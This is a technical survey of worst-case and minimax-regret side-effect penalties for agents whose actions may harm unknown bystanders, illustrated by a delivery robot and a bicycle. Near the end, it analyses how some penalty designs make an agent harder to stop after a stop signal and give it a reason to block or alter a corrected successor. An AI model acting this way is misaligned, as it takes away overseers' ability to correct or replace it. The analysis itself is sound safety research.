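# Worst-case and minimax-regret penalties for side effects on bystanders

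## Side-effect penalties and the models of people they rely on

Worst-case and minimax-regret penalties are rules for choosing a plan when an artificial agent's actions might harm people nearby and the agent does not know who they are or what they want. Under the worst-case rule, the agent judges each plan by the most harm it could do under any description of those people that the agent treats as possible. Under minimax regret, the agent judges each plan by the most it could fall short of the best available plan. Both rules modify the side-effect penalty, an older method that lowers an agent's score for damage its task description leaves out.

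Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the problem of side effects with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can hardly add one for every socket and wall that some plan might damage. They therefore proposed, among other approaches, a general penalty for changing the environment. They also noted that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to the interests of others, which is what designers care about, and that a side effect everyone likes needs no avoiding. To penalise harm directly, an agent needs some model of the people it could affect, and they thought practical systems were then a long way from having one rich enough.

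A *bystander* is a person or other agent who shares the environment, did not set the task and could gain or lose from it. A *bystander model* is one hypothesis about whether a bystander is present, what they want and how they choose their actions. *Misspecification* is any difference between the real bystander and the agent's model or models.

### The penalised score

Work on side effects usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, how the agent got there doesn't affect what comes next. For a delivery robot, a state might record the positions of the robot, its parcel and a parked bicycle. An action might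 be moving one step north, and the reward might come when the parcel arrives.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, sometimes at random with fixed odds. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to the policy. Later rewards usually count for a little less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting from state s.

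The value function assigns this number to each state. A "plan" is a policy that the agent follows from the start.

An MDP's transition function includes people's behaviour as part of how the environment changes, but representing their interests requires a second value function, which measures how well off they are. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot chef in a shared dormitory kitchen. The robot can finish the milk without harming its own cooking, but a student who wants some later goes without.

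With both value functions in hand, the agent can score a plan π under a bystander model m:

score = R(π) − λ · H(π, m)

R(π) is the expected task reward, H(π, m) is the harm that the plan does to the bystander if m is true, and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight that the designer sets. With λ = 1, one unit of harm cancels one unit of task reward, and with λ = 0, harm to the bystander doesn't count.

An earlier experiment shows that a small weight on another agent's reward can be enough to prevent a side effect. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) put two agents in a grid where both needed the same key to build a box, and added a weighted share of the second agent's reward to the first agent's. Returning the key lowered the first agent's total by 1 point (from −24 to −25) and raised the second agent's by 90 (from −123 to −33). Returning it therefore became the best policy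 once the weight exceeded 1/90, or about 0.011. A designer who knows both numbers can easily choose a sensible weight, but the choice is harder when the second agent's gain is a guess.

### Harm, and what to measure it against

Harm to a bystander is the drop in what they can still achieve, compared with a baseline course of events:

H(π, m) = max{0, V(baseline, m) − V(π, m)}

Here V(π, m) is the value, to the bystander described by m, of the situation in which plan π leaves them. This value depends on what happens to the bystander afterwards. If a bicycle is missing when its owner comes for it, the loss is measured by what the owner then fails to reach, regardless of how far the bicycle was moved.

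The floor at zero means the agent earns nothing for leaving people better off. In another of their gridworlds, Alamdari and colleagues had an agent play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the others. When the agent's reward included the average value to the others, the best policy carried the doll closer to most of them, but when only losses counted, it left the doll where it was, since moving it would have set one agent back.

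When outcomes are uncertain, it matters whether the floor applies before or after averaging. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so neither appears harmful when only averages are compared. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while treatment 1 harms no one. Richens and colleagues therefore apply the floor to each outcome and then average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise measures harm against a default decision, with zero as the lower bound.

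The baseline should be chosen as carefully as the harm function, because a bad one can make a penalty worse than having none. The obvious choice is the agent's starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a gridworld sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The customer eating the dish is an irreversible change, so an agent whose penalty measures lost options against the starting state does best by taking the dish off the belt. The agent did this with two of the three penalties they tried, while an agent with no penalty mostly left the dish on the belt.

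Comparing with what would have happened had the agent done nothing removes this incentive to interfere, but it can create another. In a second gridworld the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. Measured against inaction, the intact vase is a deviation, and under several penalties the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. (The floor on harm guards against this particular failure where the bystander wants the vase whole, since saving it leaves them no worse off.)

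A refinement called stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. It solved the vase problem in the 2018 experiments, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues advised against it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Suppose an agent must open a door to leave a house, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended running the baseline from the beginning of the episode instead. For a robot that picks one plan at the outset, the two baselines are the same: the robot stays where it is.

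Even "doing nothing" is an unreliable baseline. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that stops dead while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. If a car on a winding road would crash the moment its controller went idle, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when measured against inaction. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which a rebel group was about to destroy anyway. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, yet most people would say that the drone harmed them. Beckers and colleagues make the default an explicit part of the definition of harm and accept that people will disagree about what it should be. Richens and colleagues also allow other defaults, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice.

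Inaction remains a workable baseline for a robot whose absence would leave the street as it was. With this baseline, doing nothing counts as zero harm under every model, whoever is there.

### Penalties on the agent's own options

The best-known side-effect penalties avoid modelling people and instead measure what the agent itself could still do. Relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) averages, over all states of the environment, how much harder each has become for the agent to reach than it would have been from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) described in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue each of them, compared with doing nothing for one step.

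Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards could be random, and as few as five were enough to steer the agent away from side effects that the designers had not described to it. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that being able to reach one goal tends to go along with being able to reach many others. The penalty weight, λ, still needed tuning. They scaled the penalty so that it was exactly λ for ending the episode at the goal, against a reward of 1, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished its task. They suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but replaces the fixed λ with one that the system calibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

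However, the agent's options differ from a bystander's. A robot that moves a bicycle and can wheel it back at any time gives up almost none of its own options, but the owner may lose a morning if they come out and find the bicycle gone.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5×5 gridworlds and trained the assistant to help only the user. They then measured how much the bystander's own actions influenced the outcome three steps later, compared with a baseline in which the assistant acted at random. They tested four kinds of assistant, each with two training objectives and 100 generated layouts, and the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96% when its objective was to infer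 and serve the user's goal, and 27% when its objective was to widen the user's influence over the future. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander model explains the gap, because the influence calculation already assumed a bystander who wanders at random, so freezing them gained the assistant little. If they are right, an assumption about how the bystander moves largely protected them, though no one intended it to.

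An agent that measures a bystander's influence doesn't need to know what the bystander wants, but it still needs some model of the bystander. When Yang and colleagues added the bystander's influence to the assistant's objective, bystanders gained in 52% of the layouts where they had previously lost, but the user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also had to know which actions each bystander could take, and Yang and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic when there are several bystanders.

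Other designs assume more about people. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent estimates another's reward by imagining itself in the other's position. This needs no data about the other's goals, but it works only to the extent that the two want the same things. A delivery robot has no use for a bicycle, so it would assign no loss to moving someone's bicycle.

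### A delivery robot and a bicycle

Side-effect penalties depend on how the bystander is modelled, as this invented example illustrates. A delivery robot finds a bicycle standing across its route. It can do nothing (plan N), move the bicycle and go straight through (plan A), or take a detour (plan B). In model 1, nobody is there. In model 2, a person needs the bicycle where it stands. Moving it harms them a great deal, and the detour harms them somewhat by blocking their way for a while.

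| Plan | Task reward | Harm under Model 1 | Harm under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: move the bicycle | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| B: take the detour | 6 | 0 | 7 |

The usual way to combine the models is to average. Alamdari and colleagues take a finite set of possible value functions for the others in the environment, attach a probability to each, and weigh every plan's effects accordingly. Applied to harm, this gives

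averaged score = R(π) − λ · [P(Model 1) · H(π, Model 1) + P(Model 2) · H(π, Model 2)].

Let p be the probability that the person is there, and set λ = 1. Every plan does zero harm under Model 1, so plan A scores 10 − 22p, plan B scores 6 − 7p and plan N scores 0. At p = 0.1, A scores 7.8, B scores 5.3 and N scores 0, so the robot moves the bicycle.

A and B tie when 10 − 22p = 6 − 7p, at p = 4/15 (about 0.27). A is best below that probability, and B is best above it until p passes 6/7 (about 0.86), when staying put (N) becomes best. If the robot assumes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, it still picks A. At the true probability, A is the worst of the three plans, scoring −1 against 2.5 for B and 0 for N, but the robot can't detect the mistake from its own calculations.

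Raising λ does not solve this problem. In this example λ and p enter the scores only as a product, so setting λ to 3 with p at 0.1 has the same effect as setting λ to 1 with p at 0.3. The robot would switch to the detour, but to judge whether a λ of 3 is cautious enough, a designer has to know how far off the 0.1 value for p might be.

The harm figures carry the same risk. If p is correctly set at 0.1, A is better than B as long as moving the bicycle does less than 47 units of harm. But if the bicycle is the person's only way to get to a hospital appointment, and 60 is the fair figure, the detour is the better plan. The real bystander may also fit neither model, which is a problem with how the agent builds its set of models.

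Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They suggested that an agent might get its probabilities by watching the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing, but they did not solve the problem of acquiring a realistic distribution, and they warned that a wrong one could make a policy look good for others when it is not. A robot that has passed the same railing on a thousand mornings may have a fair estimate of how often someone comes for the bicycle. On its first day in a new street it has almost nothing to base an estimate on, yet the averaging formula gives the same result whether a figure of 0.1 comes from those thousand mornings or from a designer's hunch. This leaves open what the robot should do when it can list the possible bystanders but has no trustworthy probabilities for them.

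## Choosing the set of bystander models

A robot without trustworthy probabilities can still keep a list of the bystander models it treats as possible, called its *model set*. Researchers who study planning under uncertainty use such sets for other unknowns and call them uncertainty sets. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the unknowns are the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the set contains all the probabilities that are plausible given the data. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) gives the example of a store whose set contains all the models of customer choice, within a standard family, that fit its past sales. The paper's stated aim is for any such set to be small but still contain the truth.

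The two parts of that aim conflict. A small set may leave out the real bystander, and the robot will then ignore any harm its plans do to them, but a very large set will include somebody who objects to almost anything.

The number of models grows quickly because a bystander's presence, goals and ways of choosing can all vary. Four possible goals and three ways of choosing make twelve models of one person, and adding one for an empty street gives the robot thirteen.

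### What the bystander wants

The simplest approach is to write a few reward functions by hand. For example, one person might want the bicycle left where it is, another might want a clear pavement for a wheelchair, and a third might not care. Anyone can read and criticize such a list, but it contains only what its designer thought of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. The problem was discovered only after the manufacturer had put the product on sale in Asia. A designer who considered that some people sleep on the floor could have foreseen it without a subtle theory of human preferences.

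A designer who distrusts lists can instead include every reward function whose values stay within some bounds, such as −1 and 1 per step. Without bounds, the worst-case loss from even the smallest disturbance would be infinite. With these bounds and a discount factor of 0.99, a person's total value stays between −100 and 100, so no plan can reduce it by more than 200. But the bounds don't restrict what causes a loss, so the set includes one function under which a person loses the full 200 if the bicycle moves by a metre, and another under which they lose it if the bicycle stays.

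Bounds also put different people on one scale, a problem Alamdari and colleagues list as unsolved in their own method. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, get a common scale by restricting what counts as a goal. A goal is an event, such as the bicycle being at the railing at eight o'clock, and it is worth 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a situation is the probability that the event happens, so no one's stakes can dominate everyone else's. Their robot considers a set of goals wide enough that every possible course of events fulfils at least one. It does not estimate which goal a person really has, because Heitzig and Potham think preferences change and behaviour does not identify them.

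Heitzig and Potham don't judge a plan by the least favourable goal in this set. They measure a person's power to achieve goals in general:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the person's chance of achieving g, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results each achievable with probability ½, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. In a small gridworld, they trained a robot to increase this measure for a person stuck behind a locked door, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and got out of the way, without information about which cell the person wanted to reach. The experiment is only a proof of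 concept, with one person and one small grid, but it shows that a very wide set of goals need not leave a robot idle if the robot sums over them.

A robot can also narrow the set by watching people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Usually many reward functions fit, and some researchers keep them all instead of picking one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines this "feasible set" as all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be the best possible. It also defines a version for imperfect people, which includes every reward function under which the person falls short of the best by an amount within a known range.

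Suppose a cyclist always locks her bicycle to a railing, although she could use a rack across the road. Let Δ be how much more the railing is worth to her than the rack. If she chooses perfectly, Δ is at least 0. If her choice is at most 2 units worse than the best one, Δ is at least −2. Suppose another cyclist always uses the rack, and his choice is at most 1 unit worse than the best one. If the two have the same preferences, Δ lies between −2 and 1.

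Kim (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combines imperfect demonstrators in roughly this way. The method turns each demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality into a constraint and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. Kim proves that this set of rewards can only shrink as data come in, and that it can approach the right set without any near-perfect demonstrator, provided the data cover enough situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also finds that adding imperfect experts can shrink the set significantly.

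On a street, though, this is the wrong way to combine people. The two cyclists probably have different preferences. Δ might be 5 for her and −5 for him, and the range from −2 to 1 excludes both values. A robot would need a separate set for each person, which requires data on each person, and a source for the declared levels of suboptimality.

### How the bystander chooses

The standard model of an imperfect chooser is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. The person picks better actions more often, but not always:

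P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / [sum of exp(β · Q(b)) over all available actions b]

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β measures how reliably they follow their own interests. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action. With two actions, the chance of choosing the railing is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The robot's conclusions from a choice depend heavily on β:

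| β | Chance she picks the railing if it is worth 2 more | How far one such choice shifts the odds towards "railing worth 2 more" over "rack worth 2 more" | Δ inferred if she picks it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | not at all | none fits |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.2 times | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 times | 0.7 |

In the last column, a person who chooses the railing 80% of the time could prefer it by 0.7 units if careful or by 13.9 if careless, because the behaviour fixes only the product of β and Δ. This matters if the robot plans to move the bicycle to the rack, because Δ is then the harm, and the same observations allow a twentyfold range. A designer who isn't sure of β should therefore include several values of it in the model set, each with the goals that fit the observations.

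People also act against their interests out of habit. Heitzig and Potham give their robot a model in which a person acts from habit with some probability ν and is noisily rational the rest of the time. Suppose a cyclist is better off by 1 unit if she uses the rack instead of the railing, and β is 2. When she thinks about it, she uses the rack 88% of the time. But if she acts from habit on half of all mornings, and her habit is to use the railing, she uses the rack only 44% of the time. A robot that fits the plain noisy model to her behaviour will conclude that she prefers the railing, and more mornings of data will make it more certain.

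A person's short planning horizon can mislead a robot in the same way. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a gridworld with one reward near the bottom and another at the top. A simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom because the top is farther away than that. A noisily rational person would go to the bottom only if its reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality gets the person's preferences wrong. In their tests on random MDPs and a driving task, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

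The set could include many other biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review work on risk sensitivity and on hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. They consider it unrealistic for a behavioural model to have no errors at all.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

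A robot can't learn both a person's goals and their way of choosing just by watching them, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for an observer that knows exactly what the person would do in every state. They describe the person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes the person's skill and biases. Any pair that yields the observed behaviour is a candidate. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal.

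The candidates include pairs of models that give the bystander opposite goals but predict the same behavior. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p with goal −R acts just like p with goal R. In the noisy-rationality formula, for example, changing the sign of both β and the values leaves their product unchanged. A cyclist who uses the railing every morning may like having it there and choose well, or dislike having it there and consistently choose badly.

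Preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't let the robot rule out the second one, even though it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair, and the opposite pair needs little more than two extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are about as short as any explanation can be. They argue that a sensible account of a real person is longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is qualitative and not a proof, but the result about the opposite pair doesn't depend on it. The formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a notion that Armstrong and Mindermann admit has no settled definition.

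Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example is less contrived. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that his hand is stronger. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. They note that a friend could tell which goal she had by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but they think the friend would be relying on a great many assumptions about people.

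Without some limit on how irrational people may be, the feasible set, meaning the rewards consistent with their behaviour, contains every reward within the bounds, and more observation does not shrink it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that, for any plan an agent follows, there is a reward function in the bounded set under which the plan falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

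So the robot needs assumptions from outside its observations. The usual one is noisy rationality with a positive β, which rules out the opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong because real mistakes are often systematic. The example of the cyclist with the bad habit shows what happens when they are.

A looser assumption is a cap on how much people lose through their mistakes. If the cyclist at the railing loses at most 2 units, the robot can rule out that she would be more than 2 units better off with the rack, but not that she would be slightly better off. The set therefore still includes weak versions of the opposite goals. A designer has to guess the cap, because it can't be inferred from the same behaviour. For a cautious robot, setting the cap too high seems a better error to risk than using a wrong choice rule, because it only makes the set larger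 than necessary, while a wrong rule can exclude the true model.

Designers can also make assumptions about bystanders' goals. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* suggests that an aversion to physical harm may carry over from one agent to another, while many other rewards are specific to an agent or a task. Assuming that bystanders want to avoid physical harm could cover collisions, but not a bystander's interest in a bicycle.

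Another possibility is to borrow the judgements that people make about one another. People often agree about what somebody wants and where that person went wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people who heard an argument then changed their minds about which choice was rational. A robot that borrows its assumptions from one group of people may misread people in another group.

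Attempts to learn the biases from data have had mixed results. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns the two from people's ratings of a language model's answers. It lets each rater's reliability vary with the context and derives confidence bounds for the rewards. Such bounds could serve directly as a model set. They allow for limited data and for raters of uneven skill, but they don't cover forms of rationality other than the one the method assumes.

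### How errors in the human model carry over

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred goals will be if a designer assumes noisy rationality and that assumption is slightly wrong. In their analysis, an observer picks the reward parameters that make the observed behaviour most likely under an assumed model of the person. They measured the error in that model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

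Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward. In any environment with continuous actions, however small the allowed model error, there is a possible person who stays within it in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed. The squared error in the reward for that person is still more than half the largest possible. The proof adjusts the person's probabilities only at the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

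They then rule such people out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make you choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between person and model

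where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the reward error.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the KL divergence for particular biases, but these are very loose. For a person with five available actions and rewards of at most 1, who discounts the future by 0.9 per step when the observer assumes 0.99, the formula limits the divergence to 900. By comparison, the divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among five at random is about 1.6. Smaller biases do allow less error under the formula, but a limit of 900 is too high to help a designer build a model set.

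Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, they simulated people who planned too short-sightedly or overestimated their control over events, and found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the player from near-perfect play towards this human policy.

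In these tests the observer had very little to infer, often a single number. Hong and colleagues also assumed throughout that the data determined a unique answer, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They found a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails, and warned that anyone who relies on the limit there could get catastrophically bad results without noticing. In principle, a designer could use the limit to build a model set by estimating the reward and then including everything within the distance that the error in the human model allows. But the designer would have to know both c and the size of that error, and the limit holds only on average over possible data.

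Heitzig and Potham's method avoids inferring people's goals but still depends on the human model. When their robot can offer a person any number of options, each serving a different goal, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, this gives 6 options at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3. They also worry that faults in training could give a robot "convenient" but inaccurate beliefs about how people behave. The same could happen to a set of models if training rewarded the robot for dropping models that interfere with its task.

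### Who is there

Robots can check some of their beliefs about people in view. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) finds regions that will contain a person's future positions with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the size of each region from past errors on held-out data. The standard method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. *CoCoNav* (2026), which applies the idea to robots moving through crowds, instead limits how often the regions fail in the long run by adjusting them as the robot moves.

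This works for positions because the robot soon observes where the person went. It can't observe what the person wanted in the same way, so it has no past errors about goals to use in setting the size of a region.

People out of view are even harder to include. The robot in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* shared a gridworld with a cat and could see only the 5×5 area around itself. Its method needed the cat's position at all times, so the researchers supplied it even when the cat was out of sight. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the safety constraints cover only people within 3 metres of the robot, because covering everyone could take too much computation. That may well be enough to prevent collisions, but it would leave the bicycle's owner, who is upstairs having breakfast, out of the model set.

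In the basic version of *Be Considerate*, other people arrive and act only after the robot has finished its task. The robot needs a value function for each person but doesn't need to predict when they will come. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that this is a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are out. For people who are present at the same time as the robot, they replace the value functions with reward functions and assume that everyone else follows a fixed policy and so doesn't adapt to what the robot does.

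Their representation also leaves open how many people there are. The value functions in the robot's set may each belong to a different person, they may all be hypotheses about one person, or some may combine the interests of a whole group. This flexibility is convenient when the robot averages, but a worst-case calculation depends on which reading is meant. Suppose a detour lowers the value by 7 units under each of two value functions. The total harm is 7 if the functions are hypotheses about one person, but 14 if they belong to two people. In the second case, a robot that takes the larger of the two figures misses half the harm.

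Alamdari and colleagues give another version with a list of people and a separate list of possible value functions for each person, so the robot needs to know who might be there. Dropping the probabilities avoids the problem they left open of finding a realistic distribution, but somebody still has to supply the value functions.

One option is to let each bystander model describe everybody in the street at once. With ten possible people, and the thirteen models from earlier for each (including absence), there are 13¹⁰ combinations, or about 138 billion. If the harms add up and the people are independent of one another, the robot needn't go through them all, because the worst combination consists of the worst model for each person. Finding it takes only 130 checks per plan. But the robot is then planning for a morning when all ten people turn up, each with the goal that the plan damages most.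 A designer could reasonably assume that no more than two or three of them will appear at once, which the designer can check by counting people in the street, unlike an assumption about goals.

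## Penalising the worst case over the set

With a model set in hand, a designer can do without probabilities by charging each plan for the most harm it does under any model in the set. The *worst-case penalty* is λ times that largest harm, and the robot picks the plan with the highest

worst-case score = R(π) − λ · [largest H(π, m) over all models m in the set]

Decision theorists call this a *maximin* rule because it maximises a minimum. The task reward is the same under every model, so subtracting the largest harm gives the plan's lowest score across the set.

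Whether the delivery robot moves the bicycle or takes the detour, the worst case is Model 2, in which a person needs the bicycle where it stands.

| Plan | Task reward | Largest harm | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: move the bicycle | 10 | 22 | −12 | −1 | 5.6 |
| B: take the detour | 6 | 7 | −1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

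The robot does nothing at λ = 1, takes the detour at λ = 0.5 and moves the bicycle at λ = 0.2. Its choice changes at λ = 4/15 (about 0.27) and again at 6/7 (about 0.86). The averaging robot, with λ fixed at 1, switched plans when the probability p reached the same two values, because no plan does any harm under Model 1. The worst-case robot therefore behaves like an averaging robot that is certain the person is there.

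The worst-case robot therefore doesn't need an estimate of p, but it relies on the harm figures just as the averaging robot does. If the robot's figure for moving the bicycle is 22 units of harm and the true figure is 60, it still moves the bicycle at λ = 0.2. Its true score is then −2, whereas the detour would have scored 4.6.

The penalty weight also becomes harder to choose. At λ = 1 the robot stays put, so a designer who wants parcels delivered will be tempted to lower λ. A lower λ makes the robot less cautious about people who may not exist, but it also discounts harm to people who do. At λ = 0.5, if a person standing in the street loses 7 units to the detour, that loss counts as only 3.5.

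Adding a third model makes the rule behave less like simple pessimism about one person. Suppose the detour crosses a ramp that a wheelchair user may need. In Model 3, that person is there and the bicycle's owner isn't, so the detour does 15 units of harm and moving the bicycle does none. At λ = 0.5, A still scores −1 because of Model 2 and B now scores −1.5 because of Model 3, so the robot does nothing. Yet if it knew which model was true, it would always have a plan that beats doing nothing.

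The robot can do better by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability 4/15 and B otherwise, its expected harm is 11 under both Model 2 and Model 3. Its expected task reward is about 7.1, so it scores about 1.6, which is better than staying put. Randomising spreads the risk over the two hypotheses, but whoever is actually there still suffers the full harm if the robot picks the action that hurts them.

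### Where to put zero

A designer can also apply maximin without a separate task reward. The agent gets a set of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome, and picks the plan whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. To keep the agent's impact low, the designer shifts each function so that its expected value is zero if the agent shuts down at once. Shutting down then scores zero under every function, and the agent acts only if it expects its plan to leave none of them below zero. (If the set contains some function and its exact opposite, no plan can score above zero, and the agent may never do anything but shut down.)

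This protection can be weak because it holds only on average, given what the agent knows. Suppose a plan helps cyclists by 5 and harms wheelchair users by 3 in North Street, but helps wheelchair users by 5 and harms cyclists by 3 in South Street. An agent that can't tell which street it is in expects a gain of 1 for each group and goes ahead, although one group is certain to lose 3. The designer therefore has to give the agent everything that people there already know, much of which nobody has written down. The agent also has to predict what would happen after a shutdown, including what people would do next.

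An agent that must leave every function at zero or above may achieve very little, so a designer might add a small multiple of the task utility. The agent then maximises

ε · (task utility) + (lowest expected utility over the set)

Dividing by ε gives the worst-case score with λ = 1/ε, except that the agent also earns credit for improvements. If shutting down also has zero task utility, the chosen plan can't push any function in the set below zero by more than ε times the plan's expected task utility. With ε = 0.1 and an expected task utility of 10, the limit is 1 unit.

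The added term makes it harder to stop the agent. Suppose a robot moves a bicycle for its task, then learns from a stop signal that the task was a mistake. Moving the bicycle pushed one of the functions below zero, so the rule now favours plans that raise it again. The robot may go back to the bicycle even though the person who gave the signal wants it to stand still.

A common zero also keeps one function from dominating the set. Without it, a function that assigned about −50 to every outcome would be the lowest under every plan, and the agent would optimise that function alone. Even with a common zero, one function may be much harder to raise than the others, and the agent would spend most of its effort on it. A soft minimum, which gives some weight to every low-scoring function, would reduce this problem. The floor at zero in the definition of harm removes it, because the robot gets no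 credit for improvements. The units still matter, because if a designer records one person's losses on a scale ten times larger than everyone else's, that person's losses will determine the worst case for almost any plan that affects them.

If the set contains an incorrect function, people may eventually notice the mistake and build a successor without that function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent or alter the successor. The common zero gives some protection here too, because what happens after a shutdown includes people building the successor. Blocking the successor would push the functions it would have served below zero, which the rule forbids if those functions are in the set. If the correct function is missing from the set, nothing in the rule counts against interference.

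### Worst models and worst-off people

Alamdari and colleagues include a worst-case reward among the alternatives to their averaged one. When the agent finishes, it receives a weight times the lowest value that any value function in its set assigns to the final state. These values are not measured from a common zero. The set contains every value function with a probability above zero, so one with a one-in-a-million probability has as much influence as one that is nearly certain. They suggest using this reward to avoid rare disasters.

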